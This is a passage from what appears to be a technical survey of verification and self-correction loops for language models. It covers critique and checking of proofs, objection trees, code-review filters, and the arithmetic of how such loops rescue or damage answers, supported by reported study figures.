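A made-up calculation shows how repeated critiques and checks work together. Suppose one critique finds the flaw in a bad proof 30% of the time and invents a flaw in a sound proof 10% of the time. With eight independent critiques, at least one finds the real flaw in 94% of bad proofs, but at least one invents a flaw in 57% of sound proofs. Now suppose five independent checks, each right 80% of the time, decide by majority whether each reported flaw is real, and one confirmed flaw is enough to reject the proof. Detection is then 93%, and false alarms drop below 5%. If the five checks always made the same mistakes, false alarms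 would be about 15%, still far below the 57% without checking.

The assumption that confirming an objection is easier seems safe when the objection is that a calculation is wrong, since the checker can redo it. It is less safe when the objection is that a step lacks justification, because to dismiss it the checker may have to supply the missing argument, which can be as hard as writing the proof.

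Reviewing a critique should also be compared with running the critic again. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, then trained a smaller model on those marks. They tested the smaller model on ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions where the task is to find the first wrong step. Their F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on sound ones.

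| How the larger model produced the marks | F1 of the smaller model |
|---|---|
| One round of marking | 63.9 |
| One round, then a critique and revision of the marks | 65.8 |
| 16 rounds, majority vote on the whole solution | 66.6 |
| The same vote, then a critique and revision | 66.9 |
| 16 rounds, majority vote on each step | 67.5 |

The review did quite well for a method that used only three model calls, compared with 16 for the votes. Adding it to a vote barely helped, and when the smaller model had also learned to explain its marks, adding the review lowered F1 from 65.0 to 63.7. The reviewer in this experiment had a harder job than the meta-verifier because it had to look for missed errors as well as false ones.

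### The Huang and Yang pipeline

Objections can also go through a check without any extra training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, gave one model different instructions for each role and tried the result on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The loop runs as follows:

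1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
2. As a critic, it goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report. Each entry quotes the passage in question and calls it either a critical error or a justification gap.
3. In an optional step, it reviews the entries one by one and deletes those that aren't real faults.
4. It corrects the solution using the report, and the new version goes back to the critic.
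5. The loop accepts a solution that passes five separate checks, and gives up on one where critical errors or major gaps keep turning up.

A critical error breaks the argument, such as concluding that A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. The critic ignores everything that depends on the bad step and checks only the parts that don't. With a justification gap, the conclusion may well be true but the argument for it is incomplete, so the critic assumes the conclusion and continues checking. Both rules prevent one fault from producing many objections to later steps.

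The generator doesn't have to accept the report either. If it judges an entry to be mistaken, its instructions encourage it to reword the passage to prevent the same misunderstanding. A false objection can then lead to a clearer proof with the same mathematics.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, had previously let the same models write 32 solutions per problem and pick their best one for human grading, and they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. MathArena also ran the pipeline itself with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

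These gains are large, but they come from the pipeline as a whole, which also adds a round of self-improvement, repeated corrections and several complete attempts at a problem. The comparison doesn't show how much the review of the bug report contributes. Huang and Yang also have no measurements of the critic. Their impression from long use is that it seldom misses critical errors but sometimes flags gaps that mathematicians would not regard as gaps.

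Mahdavi and colleagues did test the critic's prompt on its own, with other models. They used 429 competition proofs that experts had graded out of 7, counted a grade of 6 or more as correct, and took the majority of five judgements as the critic's verdict. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, 95% of the proofs that the critic passed were correct, but it passed only 26% of the correct ones, a false alarm rate of 74%. With a more lenient prompt, which told it to forgive small and easily fixed slips, the same model passed 79% of the correct proofs, and 74% of the proofs it passed were correct.

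Part of the difference comes from different standards, since the human graders forgave small slips and the Huang and Yang prompt requires rigorous justification for every step. Still, a critic this strict would send most sound proofs back for correction. The review step is therefore probably more important than the label "optional" suggests, at least with a model like this one. A critic that rarely passes a bad proof is useful as a final check before acceptance, but its bug reports need checking before anyone rewrites a proof in response.

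### Asking whether a fault matters

The critic in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) works from the opposite presumption. It judges whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, and it treats the solution as innocent until a suspicion has survived four tests. First the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and lists the claims that look doubtful. For each claim it then does the following:

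1. It checks whether the final answer depends on the claim. If not, it drops the suspicion.
2. It tries to prove the claim, and drops the suspicion if it succeeds.
3. It tries to prove a corrected version of the claim. If it can't, it moves on without recording an error.
4. It puts the corrected version into the solution and works out the answer again. The fault is fatal only if the answer changes or the whole approach collapses.

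Suppose a solution says that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, but uses this only for n up to 10. The claim is false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The suspicion passes the first test because the answer depends on the claim, and it passes the second because nobody can prove a false statement. For the third test, the model can prove that the formula gives a prime for every n up to 10 by checking each one. Replacing the original claim with this narrower one leaves the answer unchanged, so the fault is not fatal. The Huang and Yang critic would report the same sentence as a critical error. That would be correct for a proof, which shouldn't contain a false statement even if its conclusion still holds.

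The third test favours the solution when there is doubt, just as Inception counts an undecided objection at the last level as invalid. A critic that detects a real problem but can't work out the correct version will drop the objection. This suits a system that only needs to pick a good solution from many candidates, but it would be a poor rule for a single answer that somebody is about to rely on.

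With this prompt and 20 verification attempts per solution, the model wrongly flagged 14% of correct solutions on MATH, a set of competition problems, and passed 17% of wrong ones. On a small sample from AIME, a harder American contest, both rates were 7%. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi didn't measure the effect of the four questions on their own. When they split each solution into pieces and checked the pieces in separate conversations, the two error rates on MATH rose to 19% and 23%. They attribute this to poor calibration. It may also be hard to tell whether a doubtful step matters without seeing how it is used in the rest of the solution.

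### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, measured how often a critic reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. In July 2026 they tested current models on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Mathematicians had checked each proof to the end, because the first mistake in a model's proof is often a harmless slip well before the real failure. They marked the first fatal error and any smaller errors that a minor correction would repair.

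Kong and colleagues scored each critic twice. The first score depended only on whether the critic called the proof valid. For the second, another model compared the critic's explanation with the mathematicians' notes, and a correct verdict counted only if the two agreed well enough. "Balanced F1" is the harmonic mean of the success rates on valid and invalid proofs. All figures are percentages.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
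|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1 with reasons, at 65.1, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to be meaningful. Out of 100 invalid proofs, GPT-5.5 would pass about 27, reject 18 with a wrong or incomplete explanation, and reject 55 with a good one. So about a quarter of its correct rejections would give the generator poor guidance. Claude Opus 4.8 usually had a good reason when it rejected an invalid proof, but it passed more than 60% of them.

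The test was harder than everyday checking, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which repeated checks by another model had disagreed. Mahdavi and colleagues also found overconfident acceptance when they had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts by a weaker model at two hard Olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Showing it a correct solution or taking the majority of five judgements did not fix this.

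GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like a conventional omission or an unimportant choice of notation. Such an omission may really be there, so a checker that tests only whether the reported fault exists would confirm it. The checker also has to judge whether the fault matters. The first and last tests in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* serve this purpose, as does the DeepSeek meta-verifier's comparison of the faults with the score.

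Rewarding a critic for its reasons seems to help, though there is little evidence. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small model on verdicts alone, the share of correct proofs among those it passed rose from 23% to 54% on one set of competition proofs. They then tested it on solutions with a known final answer, balanced so that neither the type of problem nor the writing style indicated which solutions were correct. The share rose only from 60% to 63% on this set, which could be chance. They suspect the model had mostly learned to recognise badly presented proofs.

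Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward. Their starting model rejected 51.6% of invalid proofs. Training on verdicts alone raised this to 67.3%, and training on verdicts and reasons raised it to 72.1%. Both trained models accepted about the same share of valid proofs. But the test had only 94 proofs, so the 4.8-point difference between them amounts to a handful of proofs at most.

The model that graded the explanations agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, but it only had to compare each explanation with the mathematicians' own analysis. A checker in a real loop has the harder task of determining whether the fault exists without such an analysis, so its accuracy can't be inferred from that figure. The DeepSeek meta-verifier does this harder task, but its reported results include no comparable figure.

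### Filters in code review

False alarms also waste programmers' time when AI reviews their code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions. If one function in ten had a defect, 34.7% of the rejections from its full review prompt would be of correct code. With a different set of labels for which functions were correct, the figure was 59.2%, so the result depends heavily on who decides what counts as a defect. A prompt that asked only for a verdict produced fewer false alarms, so a team that wants explanations has more reason to test a reported fault before blocking a change.

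Anthropic sells a code review tool that checks objections before reporting them. *Code Review*, the tool's documentation, describes several agents that each look for a different class of problem in a proposed change, followed by a verification step that compares their findings with how the code actually behaves. Programmers see only the findings that pass. This check is firmer than a second opinion on a proof, because one can look up or test how code behaves.

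Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that, in the company's own use, the share of code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% of reviews found something, with an average of 7.5 issues, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That last figure is impressive if engineers examined every finding, but they may have ignored some bad ones without marking them. It also reflects the agents and the filter together, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed without knowing the share of bad findings before filtering.

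Even an exact figure for the surviving findings would leave out the real bugs that the filter deleted. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) makes this point about review tools in general. A filter that tends to delete wrong findings will raise precision even if it also deletes many real ones. Suppose the agents report 100 findings, 60 of them real, and the filter deletes 50, including 15 real ones. Precision rises from 60% to 90%, but a quarter of the real bugs are lost. To detect this loss, someone has to check a sample of the deleted findings and count the real bugs.

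## Expanding claims into a tree: depth, branching and error growth

A checker that judges each objection only once must rely on the information it has at that point. Some systems instead build a tree by adding new claims beneath an old one, and more claims beneath those, as Inception does with its undecided objections. The tree gives the system more chances both to find errors and to make them. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what makes the system add a claim and how it combines verdicts up the tree.

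### What creates a child and how verdicts travel up

One kind of tree splits a claim into parts that must all be true. The claim that people on Rodrigues heard Krakatoa explode in August 1883 has at least three parts: the volcano exploded that month, people on the island heard a sound, and the sound came from the volcano. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tree to estimate whether an AI agent has completed its task, using only the record of what the agent did. A language model starts with "the agent succeeded" and splits broad claims into narrower ones, whether or not anyone doubts them, until it can check each one separately. It then estimates the probability of each claim at the bottom of the tree, and the product of these probabilities is the estimate for the whole task.

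Another kind of tree collects arguments for and against a claim. In *ART* (2026), Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues have a model write these arguments, then write arguments for and against each of them, and so on until the tree reaches a fixed depth. A judge model compares each supporting argument with each attacking one, and the results adjust the strength of the arguments. These strengths pass up the tree to give the original claim a score between 0 and 1, and the claim counts as true if its score is above 0.5.

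A system can also expand only the claims that are unresolved, as Inception does, or only those that look promising. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which looks for weaknesses in scientific papers, expands concerns that a moderator has already ruled valid and does not expand unclear ones. The verdicts on child concerns don't change the verdict on their parent, and the system adds each valid concern to the final list separately.

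Some systems mix these approaches. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores how likely a news claim is to be true and how reliable the evidence for that score is. If the evidence is too unreliable, a model splits the claim by time, place, person or cause and searches for evidence on each part. The system drops branches that have become clear, so most of its searching goes to the parts still in doubt.

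### When one valid objection is enough

Under Inception's rules, one valid objection anywhere in a branch upholds the objection at the top, and anything still undecided at the depth limit counts as invalid. Let v be the chance that the checker judges an objection valid, u the chance that it leaves the objection undecided, and b the number of follow-ups that each undecided objection produces. Let q(n) be the chance that a tree with n levels upholds its top objection. With one level there are no follow-ups, so

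q(1) = v

With more levels, the checker can uphold the objection at once, or it can leave it undecided and then uphold at least one of the b follow-ups. Each follow-up starts a tree with n − 1 levels, and all of them fail with probability (1 − q(n−1))^b. Therefore

q(n) = v + u[1 − (1 − q(n−1))^b]

If the critic raises k first-level objections and the system rejects the item when at least one is upheld, the probability of rejection is 1 − (1 − q(n))^k.

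Suppose u = 0.3, b = 3 and k = 5, and the checker upholds 3% of objections to a sound item and 15% of objections to a faulty one. The 15% figure is low because many objections to a faulty item miss the fault. For a sound item and two levels, q(2) = 0.03 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.97³), or about 0.056. With five such objections, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.944⁵, or about 25%.

| Levels | q, sound item | False alarms | q, faulty item | Detection | Balanced accuracy |
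|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 14% | 0.150 | 56% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 25% | 0.266 | 79% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 33% | 0.331 | 87% | 0.77 |
| No limit | 0.138 | 52% | 0.378 | 91% | 0.69 |

The second level is worthwhile in this example because it adds 23 points of detection and only 11 points of false alarms. The third adds about eight points of each, so the system rejects more items without getting better at telling faulty ones from sound ones. With no depth limit, balanced accuracy is lower than with a single level. Once most faulty items have already failed, extra levels can't raise detection much, but they can still make many more sound items fail by mistake.

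The product u × b also affects how many verdicts the tree needs. Here it is 0.9, so each level has on average 0.9 times as many objections as the one above, and three levels need about 14 verdicts. If u × b is above 1, the levels get larger, and a tree without a depth limit may never finish.

These numbers assume that errors are independent and that v and u are the same at every level. In practice, follow-ups often share a mistake, such as when a critic misreads the source and bases each new objection on that misreading. The extra objections then add less to both detection and false alarms than the formula predicts.

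A stricter threshold can make a deeper tree more useful. If the system requires two valid first-level objections to flag an item, the three-level tree flags about 5% of sound items and 53% of faulty ones. The one-level tree catches only slightly more faulty items and raises nearly three times as many false alarms. Developers who add levels should therefore choose the threshold again.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built OSVerify, a system that rejects a mathematical solution if it confirms a single serious error. OSVerify divides the solution's text in two, divides the halves again, and has a model look for errors in every piece and in the whole. It then pools the reported errors. To make confirmation harder, a validator judges each error several times, and the system confirms the error only if the share of "serious" verdicts reaches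 a threshold.

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on Putnam100, a set of competition problems, with the 2025 model GPT-OSS-120B. At a threshold where it wrongly rejected no more than 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify caught 70.4% of the invalid ones, compared with 38.4% for a vote among repeated judgements of the whole solution. When they allowed no wrong rejections, OSVerify caught nothing, because the only threshold that accepted every valid solution also accepted every invalid one. After they trained the validator to recognise serious errors, OSVerify caught 85.8% even under that condition. Because the pool contains so many reported errors, the system depends heavily on how well the validator can dismiss the false ones. Nie and colleagues chose these thresholds using the correct labels, so anyone using the system would need some labelled solutions of their own to set a threshold.

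### When every part must hold

A checker that mistakenly rejects one necessary part of a true claim rejects the whole claim, whereas mistakenly dismissing one objection may do little harm because another objection can still expose the fault. If the checker wrongly rejects 3% of true parts, it rejects a true claim with five parts 14% of the time, the same figure as for five objections at one level. Depth then raises the error rate much faster, because every claim splits, including the ones nobody doubts. Three levels of three-way splits produce 27 parts, and the checker would reject a true claim 56% of the time.

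King and colleagues multiply probabilities instead of collecting yes-or-no verdicts, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one of their examples, an agent enrolled an employee in health insurance. Each step received a confidence between 0.93 and 0.96, yet the estimate for the whole task was only 0.58. In another, the agent entered a status that the system didn't accept, then corrected it and finished the task. The tree included the rejected entry but not the correction, so the claim that the agent had followed the rules got 0.10. Two other claims got 0.95 and 0.93, but the overall estimate was still only 0.08. A person could at least trace the low estimate to that one claim and overrule it.

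Multiplying the probabilities of the parts also assumes that the parts are independent. Under that assumption, ten parts at 0.95 each have a 0.60 probability of all being true. The real probability could be as high as 0.95 if the parts tend to be true or false together, and as low as 0.50 if no two are ever false together.

Even so, the tree's estimates were much closer to actual success rates than the model's direct answers. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a collection of office tasks, Qwen-3.8 27B was badly overconfident when asked directly how likely it was that the agent had succeeded. The average gap between its confidence and the actual success rate was 0.49, compared with 0.13 for the tree. Some of this improvement probably comes from the multiplication, which lowers every estimate and so helps when a model is overconfident. When King and colleagues rescaled both sets of estimates using labelled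 examples, the gap shrank to 0.16 for the direct answers and 0.07 for the tree.

The tree was not clearly better than the direct question at telling successes from failures. Given one successful and one failed office task, it assigned higher confidence to the successful one about 62% of the time, against 60% for the direct question. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the figures were 57% for the tree and 66% for the direct question. These estimates are useful for deciding how much to trust an agent overall, but they are a weak guide to which of its outputs to check first.

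Splitting a claim badly can introduce errors before anyone checks the parts. King and colleagues had three AI judges test whether each part was necessary for the claim above it. In Qwen's trees for the office tasks, the judges found only 42% to 64% of the parts necessary, depending on the judge. Each unnecessary part gives a true claim another way to fail. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) raises the same concern about fact-checking, where an error in the split or in the verdict on one part can lead to a wrong verdict on the whole claim. Splitting too little is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes cases in which a model treated a statement with several parts as a single unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of them.

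### More arguments from the same memory

In a tree of arguments, each argument moves the score only part of the way, so a mistake doesn't necessarily decide the result, though a single exchange two levels down can reverse it. Suppose that a claim in ART starts with a score of 0.5 and has one supporter with strength 0.8 and one attacker with strength 0.4. The supporter is ahead by 0.4, so the claim moves 40% of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.7. Suppose also that, at a second level, an attack on the supporter is 0.6 stronger than the argument defending the supporter. The supporter then loses 60% of its strength and drops to 0.32. This puts the original attacker slightly ahead, and the claim ends at 0.46, which counts as false.

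Wadhwa and colleagues tested trees with one and two levels on medical exam answers (MedClaim), multi-step reasoning questions (StrategyQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). About half of the claims in each set were true. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. ArgLLM is an earlier method that builds the same kind of tree but scores each argument separately instead of comparing pairs.

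| Method | MedClaim | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 76.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.3 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| ART, one level, one argument per side | 69.0 | 75.8 | 79.4 |
| ART, one level, two arguments per side | 67.4 | 75.4 | 80.2 |
| ART, two levels, one argument per side | 56.0 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| ArgLLM, one level, one argument per side | 67.7 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
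| ArgLLM, two levels, one argument per side | 67.1 | 68.2 | 74.8 |

Adding the second level lowered ART's accuracy by 13 to 18 points here, and lowered it for all five models on all three tests. Depth alone can't explain this, since ArgLLM lost almost nothing on two of the tests and gained six points on the third. The problem seems to be ART's comparisons. With one argument per side, a single comparison at each node strongly affects the result, and ART's scores for the original claims also tend to be further from 0.5 than ArgLLM's, so an error in one comparison can have a large effect further up the tree.

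Neither tree did as well as asking this model the question directly. ART looks nothing up, so all of its arguments come from what the model already knows, and a second level mostly gives the judge more text to misjudge. Wadhwa and colleagues also value the tree because a reader can see which argument decided the verdict and dispute it. The four smaller models gained more from a one-level tree. With the 70B model as judge, the tree beat direct questioning in 11 of 12 tests. When each model judged its own arguments, the tree still won in seven, usually by only one or two points. A stronger judge therefore explains much of the improvement but not all of it.

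### Five skeptics and one level of follow-ups

Tree-of-Concerns reads a machine-learning paper and looks for limitations that its authors did not acknowledge. It has five skeptics, all running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each looks for one class of problem: overbroad claims, weak experiments, gaps in the theory, details missing for replication, or unfairness to particular groups. The skeptics can't see each other's concerns, so an obvious early criticism doesn't draw all of them towards the same point. Each concern goes through four steps:

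1. The skeptic states one concern and supports it with a quotation from the paper.
2. An advocate replies on behalf of the authors. It can point to a passage that answers the concern, but it must admit the limitation if the paper contains no answer.
3. The skeptic revises the concern in light of the reply or withdraws it.
4. A moderator rules the concern valid, deflected or unclear, and decides whether to expand it.

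The moderator expands a valid concern if at least two of three conditions hold: the concern points to a deeper problem, the evidence supports a more specific claim, and a follow-up would add new information instead of rephrasing the concern. An expanded concern gets up to two children, which go through the same four steps and can't have children themselves.

One of the test papers presents DDSP, a method for generating audio. The skeptic assigned to look for overbroad claims objected that the paper claimed broad applicability but tested only instruments and voices that produce one note at a time. The moderator ruled this valid and asked two follow-up questions. One led to the more specific objection that the method's model of sound can't handle drums, and the other to the objection that the paper had shown "high-fidelity generation" only for single notes. The theory skeptic withdrew because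 the paper contained no proofs to check.

A single model call, termed the "panel", then reviews every valid claim from all five points of view. Of 908 claims, the panel endorsed 510, merged 171 with overlapping concerns, reduced the severity of 155, moved 70 to another category and rejected two.

The benchmark has 414 papers with 1,905 unacknowledged limitations, taken from peer reviews and from later papers that criticised the work. The scores below come from 100 papers that the developers set aside for testing, which have 575 of the limitations. Another model checked whether each output matched a listed limitation. *Coverage* is the share of listed limitations that a system's first five or ten outputs match, and *precision* is the share of all its outputs that match one.

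| Version | Coverage, first 5 (%) | Coverage, first 10 (%) | Precision (%) | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skeptic, one call | 23.7 | 32.6 | 22.5 | $0.08 |
| One general skeptic with debate | 7.6 | 7.6 | 24.0 | $0.48 |
| Five skeptics, no children, no panel | 14.9 | 14.9 | 21.4 | $1.35 |
| Five skeptics with children, no panel | 26.0 | 34.0 | 34.6 | $2.15 |
| Full system | 27.2 | 36.1 | 40.3 | $2.40 |

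The full system is much more precise than a single skeptic but finds only slightly more of the listed limitations, at 30 times the cost. The developers argue that the design explains the gain, because another system that makes about 40 calls per paper reached a precision of only 11.7%. But they didn't make the natural comparison at equal cost, which is to run the single skeptic 30 times and keep its most frequent concerns. When Huang and colleagues compared debate among copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote, the majority vote did better once the budgets were equal.

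Most of the improvement within the system came from the child claims. Without them, five skeptics can produce at most five claims, so coverage of the first five outputs is a fairer comparison than coverage of the first ten. The child claims raised it from 14.9% to 26.0%. They also raised precision from 21.4% to 34.6%, probably because a specific concern matches a reviewer's criticism more easily than a general one. The panel added another 5.7 points of precision, presumably by merging duplicates, since it rejected almost nothing. Duplicates count as errors if they match the same limitation.

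The developers also tried a second level of children, which raised the number of follow-up branches per paper from 5.2 to 14.8. Coverage of the first ten outputs rose from 36.1% to 37.4%, but precision fell from 40.3% to 22.1%, and they decided to stop at one level. The skeptics had started to split already specific concerns into narrow or overlapping ones. By a rough estimate, the nine or so extra claims per paper produced less than one extra match.

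The additional claims were not necessarily false, despite the fall in precision. When the developers examined 100 unmatched outputs from the one-level system, they judged 40 to be real limitations, more detailed than those on the list, and 27 to be plausible but unrecorded. Another 20 were already acknowledged in the papers, and only 13 were plainly wrong. The developers were judging their own system, and counting valid unmatched outputs as correct would also raise the single skeptic's score. Still, the main drawback of the second level seems to be longer, more repetitive output, which is a serious problem if a person has to read it.

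### Follow-ups that bring in new facts

Tree-of-Concerns uses only the text of the paper, so a second level goes over the same material again. Going deeper seems more useful when each step adds evidence. *DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checks claims against DBpedia, which stores facts as links between people, places and things. DARE doesn't build a tree of claims, but after every round it must likewise either stop or look further.

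In each round, the system retrieves facts directly linked to the things mentioned in the claim and keeps the relevant ones. It argues both that these facts support the claim and that they refute it, and scores each argument from 0 to 1. If the scores differ by at least 0.5, a controller gives a verdict on the claim. Otherwise, the system also searches the links of the people, places and things it has just found.

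One claim in the test set is that the ice hockey player Aaron Boogaard came from Canada, where French is one of the languages. In the first round, the system finds that Boogaard was born in Canada but finds nothing about languages, so the scores are 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 against. In the second round, it searches the facts linked to Canada and finds that French is one of the country's languages. The scores are now 0.95 for and 0.10 against, and the system accepts the claim.

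With Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, accuracy on 9,041 claims rose steeply with the number of rounds allowed:

| Maximum rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.11% |
| 3 | 80.60% |
| 5 | 88.12% |
| 6 | 87.96% |

Going from three rounds to five gained about 680 claims. Li and colleagues think the sixth round introduced noise, but five and six rounds differ by only about 14 claims, too few to show harm. The results do show that the benefit had levelled off by then.

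Extra rounds could plausibly do harm, though, because DARE keeps the highest score that each side has reached in any round. In the Boogaard example, Li and colleagues calculate the final gap as 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. By their own rule, the score against the claim should stay at 0.45 from the first round, so the gap should be 0.50, which only just reaches the threshold. A mistaken high score is never removed, and each round is another chance to get one. This resembles the tree in which one valid objection is enough, except that here either side can benefit from the mistake.

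The new facts also need filtering, because more evidence doesn't always help, even when it all comes from the same database. When Li and colleagues passed every linked fact to the model instead of a relevant selection, accuracy fell by 15.91 points.

Following up only undecided claims makes a system less likely to give "not enough information" as its final verdict. Rolinger and Liu (2025), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, ask further questions about a claim as long as the verdict is "not enough information", up to a fixed number of rounds, and then take a majority vote across the branches. Their system ended with that verdict for only 10 of 500 claims, and it was wrong every time. They attribute the low number partly to the stopping rule, since the system usually keeps asking questions when it reaches that verdict. Dismissing undecided objections at a depth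 limit also hides which claims were left unresolved. A system can record those claims so that a person can look at them first.

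## The arithmetic of rescue and damage

Whether a loop raises accuracy depends on how well it tells right answers from wrong ones and on how many answers were right at the start. The starting number matters because a loop can only rescue wrong answers and damage right ones.

### Counting with 100 answers

Five numbers describe one pass through a loop:

- a, the starting accuracy, is the share of answers that are right before the loop begins.
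- s is the detection rate on wrong answers.
- r, the repair rate, is the chance that the generator turns a flagged wrong answer into a right one.
- f is the false alarm rate on right answers.
- h is the chance that a false alarm makes the generator spoil a right answer.

The loop rescues a share (1 − a)·s·r of all answers and damages a share a·f·h. It therefore helps when

(1 − a)·s·r > a·f·h

Suppose s = 0.8, r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and h = 1, and 50 of 100 answers are right at the start. The loop flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers, and the generator fixes 20 of them. The loop also flags 5 right answers, and the generator changes all of them to wrong ones. That leaves 65 right answers, a gain of 15 percentage points.

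Now suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right at the start. The loop flags 8 of the 10 wrong answers, and the generator fixes 4 of them. The loop also flags 9 right answers, and the generator replaces all 9 with wrong ones. That leaves 85 right answers, a loss of 5 points. A critic that helped a weak model can therefore harm a strong one, even if it is equally accurate on both models' answers.

The rates combine into a rescue rate, c = s·r, and a damage rate, k = f·h. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives the break-even accuracy as c/(c + k). In this example it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the loop raises the accuracy of a generator that starts below 80% and lowers the accuracy of one that starts above it.

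The requirement gets much stricter as starting accuracy rises. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that c must be more than a/(1 − a) times k. That multiplier is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a loop that spoils more than one in 19 right answers will therefore lower accuracy even if it fixes every wrong answer.

This arithmetic gives a rescue and a damage equal weight. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, proposes a weight for cases where one matters more than the other. If spoiling a right answer does three times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, the break-even point in the example drops from 80% to 57%.

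### Weak and strong models in practice

Zhang counted both kinds of change when 29 open-weight models reviewed their own answers. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Two of the combinations had the same rescue rate but opposite results:

| Model and test | Starting accuracy | Rescue rate | Damage rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
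| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 89% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it started with many more right answers. The small model's initial accuracy of 17% is suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues measured 71% on GSM8K for its previous version, Llama3-8B. Zhang's setup may have cut off or misread many first answers, in which case some of the rescues fixed the format and not the reasoning.

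Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors more often lay in the setup or the logic. That would lower r as a rises. But Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-70B fixed a slightly larger share of its wrong answers on GSM8K than Llama3-8B did, so the pattern isn't general.

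The damage rate can matter as much as the starting accuracy. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solutions. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 answers and spoiled 114, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama's high starting accuracy doesn't fully explain its loss, because it would have gained about 1.5 points if it had spoiled right answers at Mistral's rate of 5.8% instead of its own 27.2%.

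### Finding the rates

Comparing accuracy before and after the loop shows only the difference between rescues and damages. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 GSM8K problems, right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich shows that those totals fit anything from no rescues and 8 damages to 9 rescues and 17 damages. The first case needs a critic that finds more errors, and the last needs a generator that keeps its right answers. Telling them apart requires a record of whether each answer was right before and after the loop.

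Two loops with almost the same final score can also differ in how many answers they fix and spoil. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), unfiltered feedback left 126 of 200 answers right, and a version with 80% less feedback left 125 right. The unfiltered feedback fixed five answers and spoiled three, while the reduced feedback fixed one and spoiled none. These counts are too small to show which version is better, but someone who cares most about keeping right answers would compare the number of spoiled answers rather than the totals.

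Experiments that challenge every answer measure r and h directly, because s and f are both 1. Lee told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after each answer. With up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for the reply, Qwen3-4B fixed 43.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU and spoiled 13.6% of its right ones, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it fixed 12.3% and spoiled 8.4%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. The repair rate therefore depends partly on how many tokens the generator has to work out a new answer.

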